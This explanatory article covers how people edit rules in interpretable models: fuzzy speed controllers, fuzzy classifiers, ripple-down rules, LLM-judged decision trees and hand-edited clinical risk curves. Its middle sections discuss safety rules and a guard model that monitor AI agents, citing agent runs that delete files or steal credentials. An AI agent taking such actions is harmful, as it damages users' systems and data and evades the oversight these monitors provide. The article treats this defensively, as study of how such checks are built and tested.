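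Khalifa's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of editing conclusions, because the learning controller had 11 fuzzy sets per input, compared with the fixed controller's three, and also rescaled its inputs during the flight. More generally, these simulations measure how well a machine follows a path when it receives corrections many times a second. Operators who edit a rule once and put the robot back to work don't have those continual corrections, so they have to check for dips and other side effects themselves.

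People repairing a model can also calculate all the rules' conclusions together by least squares if they have many cases with known right answers. Ahmari and colleagues did this for their drone in 2026. The fit may still leave an error on the case that prompted the repair.

### Changing what "far" means

If a condition looks too broad in the trace, the operators can redefine a fuzzy set. Suppose they decide that no distance below 2 metres should count as far at all. They set far = (d − 2)/8 above 2 metres and zero below, and keep near = 1 − far.

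At d = 6, the degree of far drops from 0.6 to 0.5. The limit at v = 2 then falls only from 1.56 to 1.40, which is still too fast. The edit also affects cases nobody complained about, such as d = 6, v = 8, where visibility is good and the limit falls from 2.04 to 1.85. Redefining "far" changes both far-poor and far-good because they share the word, and the two "near" rules change with them.

The clear-weather case loses more speed (0.19) than the case the operators are trying to repair (0.16). That would happen with any redefinition of "far" in this model. Moving weight from the "far" rules to the "near" rules lowers the speed by 1.5 metres per second for each unit of membership at zero visibility, and by 2.0 at full visibility, because those are the differences between the rules' conclusions. To bring the reported case down to 1.0, the operators would have to make "far" begin at 4.67 metres.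 The limit at d = 6, v = 8 would then drop to 1.38, a bigger reduction than in the reported case.

They also have to update the definition of "near". If they changed "far" but left near = 1 − d/10, the two degrees at d = 6 would be 0.5 and 0.4, which no longer sum to 1. The model would still divide by the sum of the firing strengths, and the limit at v = 2 would be 1.49 instead of 1.40. The robot's one-line formula would also stop being correct.

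The operators could protect the other rules by giving far-poor its own version of "far". They could write "well clear and poor" in that rule, define "well clear" as (d − 2)/8, and keep "far" in far-good. The limit at d = 6, v = 8 then stays at 2.04, but the limit in the reported case falls only to 1.52. Even if "well clear" had zero membership at 6 metres, that limit would fall only to 1.15, the same as if they had deleted the rule. When a rule fires less strongly, the others count for more, and here they include far-good, whose conclusion is 3.0.

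Any edit to a condition changes the weights in an average, so the output can't go below the lowest conclusion or above the highest. That prevents impossible speeds, but it also means some faults can't be fixed unless a conclusion changes as well.

Some models give every rule its own fuzzy sets from the start. In *Designing fuzzy rule based classifier using self-organizing feature map* (2009, work first published in 2005), Pal, Laha and Das built such a classifier for satellite images. Each rule has a bell-shaped fuzzy set, with its own centre and width, for every band of the image. The rule that fires most strongly determines the type of land cover.

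Their training procedure edits only two rules for each example. One is the strongest rule for the correct class, with firing strength α₊, and the other is the strongest rule for any wrong class, with firing strength α₋. The procedure takes small steps that reduce the error

(1 − α₊ + α₋)²

Each step moves the correct rule's centres towards the example and widens its sets, while it moves the wrong rule's centres away and narrows its sets. If the total error or the number of misclassified examples has risen after a pass through all the examples, the procedure restores the previous rules and tries again with smaller steps. Anyone editing rules by hand can likewise keep the old rule base until the new one has passed its tests.

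Pal and colleagues trained their classifier on samples of 500 pixels from a four-band image. Training produced 19 to 27 rules, depending on the sample, and the classifier mislabeled 15% to 17% of the other 5,935 pixels. Published error rates for the same image were 23% for a standard neural network and about 15% for another type of network. These figures measure the whole method, including the step that creates the rules, so they don't show how much the tuning contributed.

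Private fuzzy sets make a rule base harder to read. For a second image, which has seven bands, three rules for the same class have sets centred on 50.9, 56.5 and 57.0 in one band. A person would probably call all three values "medium", but the rules share no definition of "medium", so a reader has to compare the numbers to understand how the rules differ.

Rescaling an input has the opposite problem, because it changes all of that input's terms at once. Khalifa's drone controller multiplied each input by a factor that depended on the largest recent value. When the errors were small, the factor grew, and words such as "large" came to mean much smaller errors. Khalifa had to cap the factors, which would otherwise grow without limit as the inputs approached zero. The rescaling also had to run more slowly than the updates to the conclusions, because those updates couldn't keep up if the meanings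 of the words changed too quickly. Correcting a distance sensor that reads too high is a good reason for the robot's operators to rescale, but slowing the robot in fog isn't.

### Changing how much a rule counts

A classifier's conclusion is a label, such as a species of iris, so it can't be raised or lowered like a number. In *Adaptive Fuzzy Rule-Based Classification Systems*, Nozaki, Ishibuchi and Tanaka (1996) instead adjust each rule's certainty, a number from 0 to 1. The classifier multiplies each rule's firing strength by its certainty and chooses the label of the rule with the largest product.

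Their method goes through a set of examples with known labels and, for each one, changes only the winning rule. If the label was right, the rule's certainty CF increases:

CF ← CF + η₁ × (1 − CF)

If the label was wrong, it decreases:

CF ← CF − η₂ × CF

The constants η₁ and η₂ are fractions that set the step sizes. An increase adds a fixed fraction of the remaining distance to 1, and a decrease removes a fixed fraction of the current value, so the certainty always stays between 0 and 1.

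Suppose a wrong rule fires at 0.6 with certainty 0.9, and the right one fires at 0.5 with certainty 0.8. The wrong rule wins, 0.54 to 0.40. With η₂ = 0.1, its certainty falls to 0.81, then 0.73, then 0.66, and after the third correction it loses, 0.39 to 0.40. A person repairing this one case could instead set the certainty directly to any value below 0.40/0.6, or about 0.67. Either way, the rule also becomes weaker for every other input it covers and may lose cases it used to classify correctly.

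Nozaki and colleagues found that the constant for increases, η₁, must be much smaller than the constant for decreases, η₂. A reasonable classifier is right far more often than it is wrong, so with equal constants most certainties would drift up towards 1 and the corrections would have little effect. They tried nine pairs of values on a small two-class problem. Whenever η₁ was at least as large as η₂, the method did not classify all the examples correctly within 1,000 passes. With η₁ = 0.001 and η₂ = 0.1, it did so in five passes with nine rules. When the certainties were not adjusted, 36 rules were needed for the same problem.

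Stopping as soon as every example is right can leave the boundary between two classes very close to the last example corrected. To prevent this, Nozaki and colleagues added a step that finds the example classified correctly by the narrowest margin, raises the certainty of the winning rule, and lowers that of its closest rival from another class. The step repeats until the narrowest margin is wide enough. Editing by hand carries the same risk. If a person lowers a rule's certainty from 0.9 to 0.66 and the correct rule then wins by only 0.01, a slightly different input may bring the fault back.

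They then tested the method on 150 irises of three species, each with four measurements, training on half the flowers and testing on the other half. Adjusting the certainties helped most when the rules were few and broad. With only two fuzzy sets per measurement, it raised accuracy on the test flowers from 69% to 92%. With five or six sets, accuracy fell slightly (from 95.3% to 94.8% with five) because the certainties had begun to fit peculiarities of the training flowers.

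An extension of the method also removes rules. It lowers every certainty by 0.1% on each pass and deletes any rule whose certainty falls below 0.1. It cut 692 rules to 43, which still classified all 150 flowers correctly. This could be dangerous in a safety system, because the method deletes any rule that never wins on a training example, however high its certainty was at the start. A rule for an emergency that the training data don't contain would be among the first it deletes.

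A rule's weight can also come from its whole record. *Fuzzy-UCS Revisited* (Shiraishi, Hayamizu and Hashiyama, 2023) builds on a system in which each rule keeps a running total of how strongly it has matched examples of each class. Its weight for a class is that class's total divided by the total for all classes. If a rule's totals add up to 40, including 30 for its own class, its weight for that class is 0.75. Fully matching one more example from another class lowers this only to 0.73, whereas Nozaki and colleagues' method would lower a certainty of 0.75 to 0.675. Using the whole record makes the rule less sensitive to a single mislabelled example, but it also makes the weight a poor tool for correcting a single serious fault.

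### Choosing the number, and keeping the rules meaningful

The diagnosis should determine which number changes, even when another edit would be easier. If the operators are content with the limit at d = 10, v = 0, where only the far-poor rule applies, they should edit the rule's condition rather than its conclusion. Lowering the conclusion would correct the reported case but also lower a limit they already accept.

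If the operators are also happy with the robot's speed on clear days, none of the edits above would be acceptable. Redefining "far" would slow the robot too much in good visibility, and giving the far-poor rule its own definition of "far" can't bring the limit down to 1.0. The model would need something new, such as a separate rule for middle distances in poor visibility.

In a classifier, lowering a rule's certainty makes sense if the rule is usually right but wins too often against a particular competing rule. If the rule's label is wrong, lowering its certainty only hides the mistake, and the classifier will still mislabel inputs that no other rule covers well.

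The operators should decide what values a number may take before they change it. The simplest constraint is a range. A speed limit can't be negative, and the robot may also have a top speed. It is better to include the range in the calculation than to correct the result afterwards, which can undo part of the repair. For example, if the operators used the equal shift and then raised near-poor from −0.06 to zero, the limit at d = 6, v = 2 would rise to 1.02.

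The conclusions should also never let the robot go faster because an obstacle is closer or visibility is worse. Checking this in the four-rule model takes four comparisons, because near-poor must not exceed near-good or far-poor, and neither of those may exceed far-good. If all four hold, the limit meets the requirement at every input, because the model interpolates between the conclusions. Lowering far-poor to 0.83 passes the check, since near-poor is still lower at 0.5. The 121-rule version would need a comparison between every pair of neighbouring rules, and the single edit at d = 6, v = 2 would fail the check.

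The order also limits the effect of editing one rule. Far-poor can't go below near-poor's 0.5, so editing it alone can't bring the reported case below 0.84. If the safe limit had been 0.7, the operators would have known before testing anything that they had to change at least one other number.

Fuzzy sets need their own constraints. The system that Shiraishi and colleagues compare with theirs describes a fuzzy set by the four corners of a trapezoid, which must stay in order from left to right for the shape to make sense. The sets for one input must also stay in order. If a model has "near", "medium" and "far", and an edit moves the centre of "medium" beyond that of "far", every rule that uses those words becomes misleading, even if its outputs improve. Neighbouring sets should overlap enough to leave no gaps, as Hostetter and Chi require. But if two sets overlap almost completely, they have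 nearly the same meaning, and a person can no longer predict which rule will matter.

Pal and colleagues treat gaps differently. Their classifier ignores any rule that fires below about 0.01. If no rule remains, it treats the input as unlike anything in its training data and leaves it unclassified. That may be acceptable for a pixel in a satellite image, but the delivery robot has to choose some speed, so its designers would need to specify what it does in a gap, such as stopping.

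## Narrowing a written rule or adding an exception

A crisp rule has no share of the output to adjust, so apart from moving a threshold, the usual way to repair it is to change which inputs it applies to. For example, the earlier crisp rule limits the robot to 0.5 metres per second when an obstacle is closer than 5 metres and visibility is below 3. The robot's operators can edit this rule in four ways.

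| Edit | Example | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Add a condition | AND the obstacle is in the robot's path | The rule applies to fewer inputs |
| Add an exception | UNLESS the obstacle is the charging dock | The rule applies to fewer inputs |
| Relax the condition | Drop the part about visibility | The rule applies to more inputs |
| Add a rule | IF the floor is wet, THEN drive no faster than 0.5 | The rule base restricts more inputs |

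An exception is logically the same as an added condition, since "unless it is the charging dock" means "and it is not the charging dock". But an exception can also have its own conclusion, such as a limit of 1.0 near the dock.

Operators can use the direction of an edit to decide which control cases to recheck. If every rule can only slow the robot down, narrowing a rule can only make the robot faster, so they should recheck the inputs where the old rule was right to slow it. Widening a rule can only make the robot slower, so they should recheck the inputs where the robot was right to drive fast. This reasoning doesn't hold for decision lists, because a rule's effect there depends on its position in the list.

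### Safety rules for AI agents

*AUTOSPEC* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) automates these four edits for rules that block dangerous actions by AI agents, which are language models that run code or control robots. Each rule combines predicates, small functions that check one property of an action and return true or false. A run counts as unsafe if any rule fires on any of its actions.

Their file-deletion example starts with a single rule that blocks every destructive command. This rule raises false alarms when the agent deletes temporary files, so the first edit adds an exception for them. The rule also misses deletions that use shutil.rmtree, a Python function that removes a folder and everything in it. The second edit adds another rule for that function, and the result is:

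Block if (the command is destructive AND the file is not temporary) OR the command uses shutil.rmtree.

The exception covers only the first rule. If the agent uses shutil.rmtree to clear a temporary folder, the new rule blocks it, bringing back the kind of false alarm that the first edit removed. Anyone who adds a rule should check whether it needs the old rules' exceptions too.

The program AutoSpec chooses its edits by comparing the rules with recorded runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. A false alarm means a rule is too broad, and a missed unsafe run means the rules are too narrow. A logic solver then looks for the smallest combination of predicates that holds in the missed runs but not in the false alarms.

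In another of the paper's examples, a rule that blocked all network calls raised false alarms on nine scripts that ran a package manager, a tool for installing software, so AutoSpec added an exception for package managers. The rule also missed a script that stole credentials, because the script reached the network indirectly, so AutoSpec added a second rule for scripts that read credentials and contact an outside host. AutoSpec tests every candidate edit on all the labelled runs and keeps the best one only if the overall score improves.

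Ma and colleagues started from rules that experts had written for an existing safety system. The table shows the errors before and after AutoSpec edited those rules.

| Type of agent | False alarms before | Unsafe runs missed before | False alarms after | Unsafe runs missed after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runs code | 31 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Controls a household robot | 0 | 35 | 4 | 3 |

The experts' rules were too broad for one type of agent and too narrow for the other, and the edits corrected most of the errors in both. Ma and colleagues say these results come from runs that AutoSpec hadn't used for editing. But the household figures work out to 52 unsafe runs, which is every unsafe run in that dataset.

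A separate test is a better guide to new cases. AutoSpec learned rules from 70% of the runs, and the researchers tested them on the other 30%. The rules for code caught 92% of the unsafe runs and raised no false alarms. The household rules caught 89%, and a fifth of their alarms were false.

Narrowing can easily go too far. The researchers also tried a version of AutoSpec that ranked predicates by simple coverage statistics instead of using the logic solver. On new runs of the code agent, it eliminated all 31 false alarms but missed 26 unsafe runs, whereas the experts' rules had missed one. This happened even though it also accepted only edits that improved its score on the runs it learned from.

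Some errors need several edits at once. Widening a rule to catch a missed case can create false alarms, which then need an exception. When the researchers allowed only one edit at a time, the rules for code reached an F1 score of 0.72 after ten rounds, while the full program reached 0.98 after four. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the rules catch most unsafe runs and raise few false alarms. A person who tests each small edit separately may likewise reject an edit that would have worked together with the next one.

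The predicates also limit what any edit can do, as the robot's readings did with the wet floor. AutoSpec has between 16 and 24 predicates for each type of agent. The errors that remain after editing can help people decide which predicate to write next.

### Ripple-down rules

AutoSpec tests each edit on every labelled run it has. An older method, ripple-down rules, limits where an edit can have an effect, so there is much less to check. Paul Compton and his colleagues developed it after struggling to maintain Garvan ES1, a program that had interpreted thyroid tests since 1984. According to Gaines and Compton, in *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, the program had about 650 rules, and small changes could have large effects elsewhere because the rules interacted. Its maintainers could add about two rules a day, compared with ten an hour after they rebuilt it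 with ripple-down rules.

In the new design, every rule can have exceptions, which the program tests only when the rule's own condition holds. If no exception applies, the rule's conclusion stands. If one applies, its conclusion replaces the original, unless it has an exception of its own that also applies. Every case therefore gets its conclusion from exactly one rule. When that conclusion is wrong, the expert adds an exception to that rule without changing the rule.

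The program also stores each rule's cornerstone case, the case that led the expert to write the rule. In Gaines and Compton's example, Rule 25.11 gave diagnosis 11 to patients with two low thyroid readings and a high level of TSH, the hormone that stimulates the thyroid. Its cornerstone case was case 25. Case 41 met the same conditions, but its correct diagnosis was 15.

The expert compared the two cases and found several differences, including that the record for case 41 described the patient as sick while the record for case 25 did not. The expert used this difference to add an exception to Rule 25.11: IF the patient is sick, THEN the diagnosis is 15. Case 25 doesn't meet the new condition, so it keeps diagnosis 11. The exception can change the diagnosis only for patients who would otherwise have received diagnosis 11 from this rule.

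Adding "AND the patient is not sick" to Rule 25.11 would have been a worse repair. That rule is an exception to a broader one, which gives diagnosis 32 to patients with the two low readings, so Case 41 would have gone back to the broader rule and received another wrong diagnosis. Gaines and Compton also argue against amending rules directly, because the expert would have to consider the broader rule's cases as well.

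The comparison protects the stored case, but it doesn't establish that the exception is right for other patients. If diagnosis 11 is correct for some sick patients under Rule 25.11, they will now get diagnosis 15, and checking a single healthy cornerstone case won't reveal the mistake. The expert could have made side effects less likely by requiring several of the differences instead of one, but the exception would then have applied to fewer patients.

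Experts sometimes have to correct their corrections. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, reports that in tests and simulations the corrections usually went two or three rules deep. If two patients have identical records but need different diagnoses, the expert has to record something new about them.

Exceptions are harder to contain when a case can have several conclusions at once. In an example from a help page by PKS, which sells ripple-down rules software to laboratories, one rule adds comment A to a report when attribute a is 1. An exception replaces A with comment B when attribute b is also 1. A user then writes a second exception that replaces A with comment C when attribute c is 1.

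A stored case has all three attributes at 1 and currently receives only comment B. The new exception also applies to this case, so it would receive both B and C. The software displays the case before the user finishes the rule. The user can accept the change or add the condition "b is not 1" to the new exception, so that the stored case still receives only B.

The same error can come from more than one rule. In one of Richards's examples, one rule identifies an animal as a frog because it croaks, and another because it eats flies. A toad that does both needs an exception to each rule. In commercial versions, the expert writes the first exception and the software adds it to the other rules that give the same wrong answer. An expert who wants to withdraw a conclusion without replacing it can add an exception called a stopping rule.

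Medical laboratories have long used the method. By 2009, according to Richards, 14 laboratories had built about 100 rule bases with the PKS software and processed an estimated 30 million patient reports. Adding a rule took about a minute, even in rule bases with thousands of rules. These figures are good evidence that the edits are quick, but they don't show how often an exception had side effects on cases nobody had stored.

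*Human-Centric Goal Reasoning with Ripple-Down Rules* (2024) uses the method to choose goals for software agents. The default is to do nothing, which is wrong when somebody is buried, so an exception sets the goal of digging them out. The program stores a copy of the agent's state at the time of the edit as the new cornerstone case. In *Paul Compton's home page*, Compton also describes using such rules to override a separate model's errors without changing that model.

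### When a language model judges the condition

A short function can check whether a Python command uses shutil.rmtree. A condition such as "the advertisement promises to make people taller" is harder to check because it requires interpreting the advertisement. In *SemTree*, Gao, Ding and Sun (2026) use a model they call the judge to do this. They arrange written questions in a decision tree, and the judge answers each one with yes, no or unknown, along with a probability for each answer.

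One of their examples is a Chinese e-commerce policy that prohibits claims about growing taller unless they concern children's development. The researchers first asked the judge about the whole rule in a single question. They then asked separately whether the listing makes such a claim and whether the claim concerns minors. They tried both versions on 65 listings.

| Version | Violations caught | Violations missed | False alarms |
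|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 18 | 0 | 24 |
| Separate exemption question | 15 | 3 | 5 |

The separate question removed 19 false alarms, but the judge wrongly exempted three listings that the single question had caught. If a missed violation does more harm than about six false alarms, the platform was better off with the single question.

One of the three missed listings advertised a "height-growth artifact" made from seaweed calcium. The judge correctly recognised the claim, then gave a probability of 0.51 that it concerned minors, although the listing didn't mention any. A reviewer can change that answer to no and run the tree again, and the listing then counts as a violation. This corrects one listing. To correct others like it, the reviewer has to find out what went wrong and choose one of three repairs:

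- If the question is ambiguous, the reviewer rewords it. The judge then has to answer the new version for every case that reaches it, so the edit can also change decisions that were right.
- If the question is clear but the judge answered it wrongly, the corrected answer becomes a training example for the judge. This is fine-tuning, not a rule edit, and it can affect the judge's answers to other questions.
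- If the answers are right but the tree combines them wrongly, the reviewer changes the tree.

The seaweed listing looks like the judge's mistake, since nothing in it referred to a child. But the answer was so close to even that clearer criteria might also have corrected it. The reviewer can test this by rewording the question and asking again.

Gao and colleagues tested how often they could locate errors like this one in sorting bank customers' messages into 77 topics. The first tree got 553 of 3,079 messages wrong. In 542 of those cases, the judge had answered at least one question on the path incorrectly, so the researchers knew where to look.

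The figure is so high partly because each question asks whether the message belongs to a particular topic or group of topics. The correct topic therefore determines the correct answer to every question, and a message that gets only correct answers will nearly always reach the right topic. For most written policies, a person would have to decide the correct answer to each question before anyone could trace errors this way.

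The researchers then repaired the system in two steps. First, they chose a better threshold for turning the judge's scores into answers, which raised accuracy from 82.0% to 84.8%. Second, they reviewed 122 disputed answers from the training data, confirmed that the judge was wrong in 83 of them, and trained the judge on those 83. In the same step, they reworded 14 ambiguous questions and refitted the tree. Accuracy rose to 86.2%. About two thirds of the total gain came from changing the threshold. Because the researchers made the other changes together, the results don't show how much the rewording helped.

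In their largest test, a repair raised overall accuracy but had many side effects. Each case has a written rule, a person's situation and a question about whether the rule applies. Besides yes or no, the system can answer that the rule is irrelevant or that it needs more information. A language model read cases that the tree had got wrong and wrote eight new questions for the tree. The researchers then refitted the tree, and accuracy on 8,276 test cases rose from 64.4% to 67.7%.

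That gain of 274 cases is the difference between the 975 decisions that the new tree corrected, about a third of the old tree's errors, and the 701 that it broke, 13% of the decisions that had been right. Refitting can change the whole tree, including branches that had nothing to do with the errors, whereas a ripple-down exception applies only where one particular rule gave the conclusion.

People can tell that some changes to a tree are safe just by reading it. In the tree from the same test, two questions lead to the same decision whatever the judge answers. They came up in 1,786 test cases without affecting any outcome. A reviewer can delete both and be certain that no decision will change, whichever model acts as the judge.

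### Whether the model follows the new wording

The effect of rewording a question, by contrast, depends on how the judge interprets the words. Gao and colleagues put one question to two judges for the same 5,243 cases. One answered yes 199 times and never answered unknown, while the other answered yes 2,156 times and unknown 1,244 times. A tree fitted to an earlier judge's answers was right in only 47.9% of the test cases when run with a new judge, compared with 64.4% for a new tree fitted to the new judge's answers. Replacing the judge can therefore undo a repair even if nobody edits the questions or the tree.

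Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026) tested directly in *Jev-Guard* whether a model follows edited rules. Their model, which has about two billion parameters, checks an AI agent's actions against written policies. It labels each action "compliant" or "violation" under the policy and separately classifies it as safe or unsafe.

The researchers kept the model frozen and changed only the text of the rules. In one test, they narrowed a policy that let public announcements go to employees and partners so that it allowed only employees. Sending one to a partner was a target case, because the answer should change from compliant to violation. Sending one to an employee was a control case. They wrote 30 target cases and 30 control cases, divided equally among five kinds of rule.

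| Output | Target cases right | Control cases right |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant or violation | 21 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Safe or unsafe | 30 of 30 | 24 of 30 |

Neither output was reliable on both sets. The compliance output was right on every target case about recipients, publication and storage location, half of those about security work, and none of those about how long an agent may keep data. With only five kinds of rule, the overall rate of 70% is a poor guide to how the model would handle another kind. Hu and colleagues give a range of 30% to 100%.

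The data-retention cases show how serious the failure was. The old rule let an agent keep data for up to 90 days, and the new rule lowered the limit to 30. After the edit, the model still classified a 90-day request as compliant, but also as unsafe. It gave the same two answers for a 14-day request, which both versions of the rule allow, so no method of combining the answers could block the first request and permit the second.

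All six errors on the control cases were 14-day requests like this one, which the model had also classified as unsafe before the edit.

Editing the categories that the model chooses from caused other failures. Hu and colleagues split "credential access" into two categories, one for reading password files and one for reading files of API tokens, which programs use to identify themselves. When an agent opened a file named passwords_0.json, the model should have chosen the first new category, but it chose "benign workspace action". The model failed on all four cases that needed the new distinction, but still scored 83% overall because it was right on the 20 that didn't.

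Some edits changed the outputs without changing any meanings. The model was right in 23 of 24 cases with the original list of categories, and in 18 when the researchers reversed the list. When they added an intermediate level to the policy tree, which groups the policies by subject, the number of cybersecurity cases that reached the right policy fell from 40 to 22 out of 50. The other subjects were unaffected. Moving an existing policy to a different place in the tree did no harm.

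Even when the model follows an edited rule, the agent's behaviour may stay the same. In Hu and colleagues' system, a separate check determines whether an action may go ahead. It uses a default policy and a description of what the user has authorised, not the edited rule. The researchers deliberately separated this check from the model's diagnosis because an investigator may have a good reason to save a phishing email that the model correctly classifies as harmful. But this means that an operator who shortens the limit for keeping data changes only the diagnosis. To stop the agent from keeping data for 90 days, the operator would also have to change the default policy or the authorisation, then test whether the check blocks the request.

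When ordinary code applies a rule, a person can usually tell from the text which inputs an edit will affect. When a language model applies it, the output depends on more than the text, so the person has to run the edited rule to find out what it does, and the results hold only for that model. It therefore makes sense to leave as little as possible to the model's judgement. Code can check a 30-day limit exactly by comparing two numbers, but deciding whether an advertisement is about children still requires a model that can read it.

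## Correcting a clinical risk model by hand

In a medical risk model, the conditions are usually based on measurements such as temperature, so ordinary code can apply them exactly. It is harder to decide how much risk each range of values should add. A generalised additive model stores these amounts as curves that a doctor can read and redraw.

### One curve for each input

To score a patient, the model reads the height of each curve at that patient's value and adds the heights to a fixed starting score:

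score = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₖ(xₖ)

Here β₀ is the starting score, x₁ to xₖ are the patient's values, and f₁ to fₖ are the curves. The score is the logarithm of the odds, and the model converts it into a probability:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−score))

A score of 0 means a risk of 50%, and a score of −2.2 means a risk of 10%.

Many of these models divide each input into narrow ranges and give each range a constant value, so the input's curve looks like a staircase. Each step works like a crisp rule, such as "IF the temperature is between 103 and 104°F, THEN add 0.9 to the score." Exactly one step of each curve applies to any patient.

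Raising a step is like editing a rule's conclusion, except that the model adds the conclusions instead of averaging them, so there are no shares to work out. If a doctor raises a step by 0.2, the score of every patient on that step rises by 0.2. The effect on the probability depends on the rest of the score. A patient with a score of −2.4 goes from a risk of 8.3% to 10.0%, and a patient with a score of −0.2 goes from 45% to 50%.

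### Why asthma seemed to protect patients

The best-known case for such edits began in the mid-1990s, when a large American project compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others at home. According to Caruana, Lou and colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, one program learned readable rules from patient records, including a rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

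The records accurately showed that pneumonia patients with asthma died less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. But their lower death rate depended on that care, so a model used to decide who needs a hospital bed shouldn't count it as a reason to send them home. Following the rule would have denied prompt treatment to the people it had been saving.

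Neural networks were the most accurate models in the project, and the researchers assumed that the networks had learned the same pattern. The researchers knew several ways to correct it, but they still rejected the networks for use on patients because they couldn't see what other patterns might need correcting. For example, pregnant women might also have received especially intensive treatment, which could have made their risk look lower than it was.

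Caruana and colleagues later trained an additive model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, and it too gave asthma a negative score. They proposed setting the score to zero or making it positive. *GAM Changer* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2021) demonstrates an editing tool on a version of the model with an asthma score of −0.2. Raising that score to zero increases an asthma patient's predicted odds of death by 22%.

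Zero is a cautious value for asthma's effect on risk, but it is probably still too low, since Caruana and colleagues say that asthma patients face a much higher risk if they aren't hospitalised. The right value can't be estimated from the records because they mostly cover patients who received the treatment. Test accuracy doesn't help either, because patients in the test data received the same care as those in the training data, so a model that treats asthma as protective will tend to score better on them.

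Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain show the same pattern as asthma. Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the pneumonia data in *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*. After adjusting for the other recorded inputs, they found that the odds of death were 20% lower with a history of asthma, 18% lower with chronic lung disease and over 30% lower with a history of chest pain.

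Treatment can also distort the risk curve for a measurement. In more recent intensive-care records, Lengerich and colleagues found that risk was highest at moderately raised levels of creatinine, a sign of poor kidney function, and lower at very high levels. Doctors used continuous kidney replacement therapy much more often once creatinine passed certain thresholds, which probably explains the drop. A dip in a risk curve may therefore show where patients depend most on treatment.

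### Editing a sepsis model

*Interpretability, Then What?* (Wang, Kale and colleagues, 2022) describes the main documented case of a doctor repairing such curves. The paper's tool, GAM Changer, displays one curve at a time and lets the user select and change a segment. A physician on the team had trained a model of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, on data from 26,564 child patients. The physician used GAM Changer to edit the model after discussing the edits with three other researchers on a video call.

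| Input and range | Shape before the edit | Edit | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, 95 to 96.5°F | Peak near 96 | Straight line across the peak | Nothing in physiology makes 96 riskier than 95 |
| Temperature, 103 to 104°F | Dip in a plateau | Flattened | The dip could make feverish children look healthier than they are |
| Temperature, 104 to 105.5°F | Several small dips | Made to rise or stay level | The dips don't fit medical knowledge |
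| Breathing rate more than 21 below normal | Risk falls | Flattened | No physiological explanation |
| Breathing rate 7 to 40 above normal | Risk fluctuates | Made to rise or stay level | Risk should only increase as breathing gets faster |

The physician feared that a child could die because their temperature fell into one of the dips and the model raised no alarm. The model predicts whether a child received sepsis treatment, so a dip can reflect what doctors did as well as how ill the children were. The dip at 103 to 104°F, for example, may have appeared because doctors waited to see whether medicine would bring the fever down before treating for sepsis.

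For the last edit in the table, the team used the tool to find the curve that never falls and differs least from the original, giving more weight to ranges with more patients. They had considered a straight line, but it would have erased the curve's plateau between 8 and 28 breaths above normal. That range is common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis, who often breathe fast without having sepsis.

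Some edits also depended on which kind of error the physician preferred. The model gave children with very low blood pressure a lower risk than those with moderately low pressure. The physician raised the predicted risk at the lowest pressures, even though the most extreme readings were probably measurement errors, because a false alarm is safer than a missed case of sepsis. Wang and colleagues note that they would edit a model for prostate cancer screening differently, since false alarms do more harm there.

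Before the edits, the sepsis model had an AUC of 0.865, meaning it had an 86.5% chance of ranking a randomly chosen treated child above a randomly chosen untreated one. Wang and colleagues give no figure for the edited model, so the edits' effect on its accuracy is unknown.

The researchers report the effect of one edit to the pneumonia model's age curve. The curve dropped sharply after 100, giving patients over 100 about the same risk as people 30 years younger. The researchers raised it to the level for patients slightly under 100. Accuracy on a sample of 5,000 patients fell by 0.0004, or two patients. Only 28 patients in the sample were old enough for the edit to affect them, and the model now wrongly predicted death for two of them. The edit therefore had a negligible effect on overall accuracy but introduced errors for 7% of the patients it affected.

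### Seven data scientists and a loan model

Wang and colleagues also asked seven data scientists to try the tool on a model that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. The participants rated it 6.14 out of 7 for ease of use, and all seven gave it the top score for enjoyment. They were likely to be receptive, because they had all built additive models at work and the researchers recruited them through the website of a software library for such models. The researchers didn't test whether the participants' edits improved any decisions.

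The study showed that experts can read a curve the same way and still edit it differently. The predicted chance of repayment rose as an applicant's debts increased from 0% to 3% of income. Five participants thought this made sense, because people with almost no debt may have little experience with loans. Two of them still removed the rise, one to make the relationship between debt and repayment consistent and the other to avoid penalizing people for having no debt. A third kept the rise, and a fourth would not have changed it without asking finance experts.

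Some participants already had to edit models for legal reasons. Lenders must explain their decisions to applicants, and an odd bump in a curve can produce an explanation that makes no sense to the person who was refused.

### One edit for every patient with the same value

A curve can't include a second condition, so when a doctor raises the asthma score, it rises equally for a patient with mild asthma and for one who has needed intensive care. Likewise, the blood pressure edit raises the score for children in shock and for healthy children with a faulty reading. A crisp rule could separate these two groups of children with an added condition, such as "AND a second reading confirms it".

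Additive models can include terms for pairs of inputs, so an edit could apply only to, say, asthma patients over 65. But these terms are harder to read. In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission* (Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues, 2022), a team with two senior physicians inspected a model that predicts which patients will soon return to intensive care. The team removed all five of the model's paired terms because nobody could work out what they meant clinically.

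### When two inputs carry the same pattern

Editing one curve can also leave part of the fault in another. Suppose that intensive treatment lowered the scores of asthma patients by 0.6 in the training data, and that the records list an inhaler for every patient with asthma and for nobody else. The model can assign the reduction to either input or divide it between them. Its predictions are the same whenever the two scores sum to −0.6, so the data can't determine the split.

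The table shows four possible splits for a patient who would otherwise have a score of −2.2, or a risk of 10.0%.

| Asthma score | Inhaler score | Risk before the edit | Risk with asthma set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 0.0 | 5.7% | 10.0% |
| −0.3 | −0.3 | 5.7% | 7.6% |
| −0.1 | −0.5 | 5.7% | 6.3% |
| +0.2 | −0.8 | 5.7% | 4.7% |

Setting the asthma score to zero fully corrects the fault only in the first model. In the last model, asthma appears to raise the risk, as a doctor would expect, so nobody would think to edit its score. But that model still gives asthma patients the same low risk as the other three.

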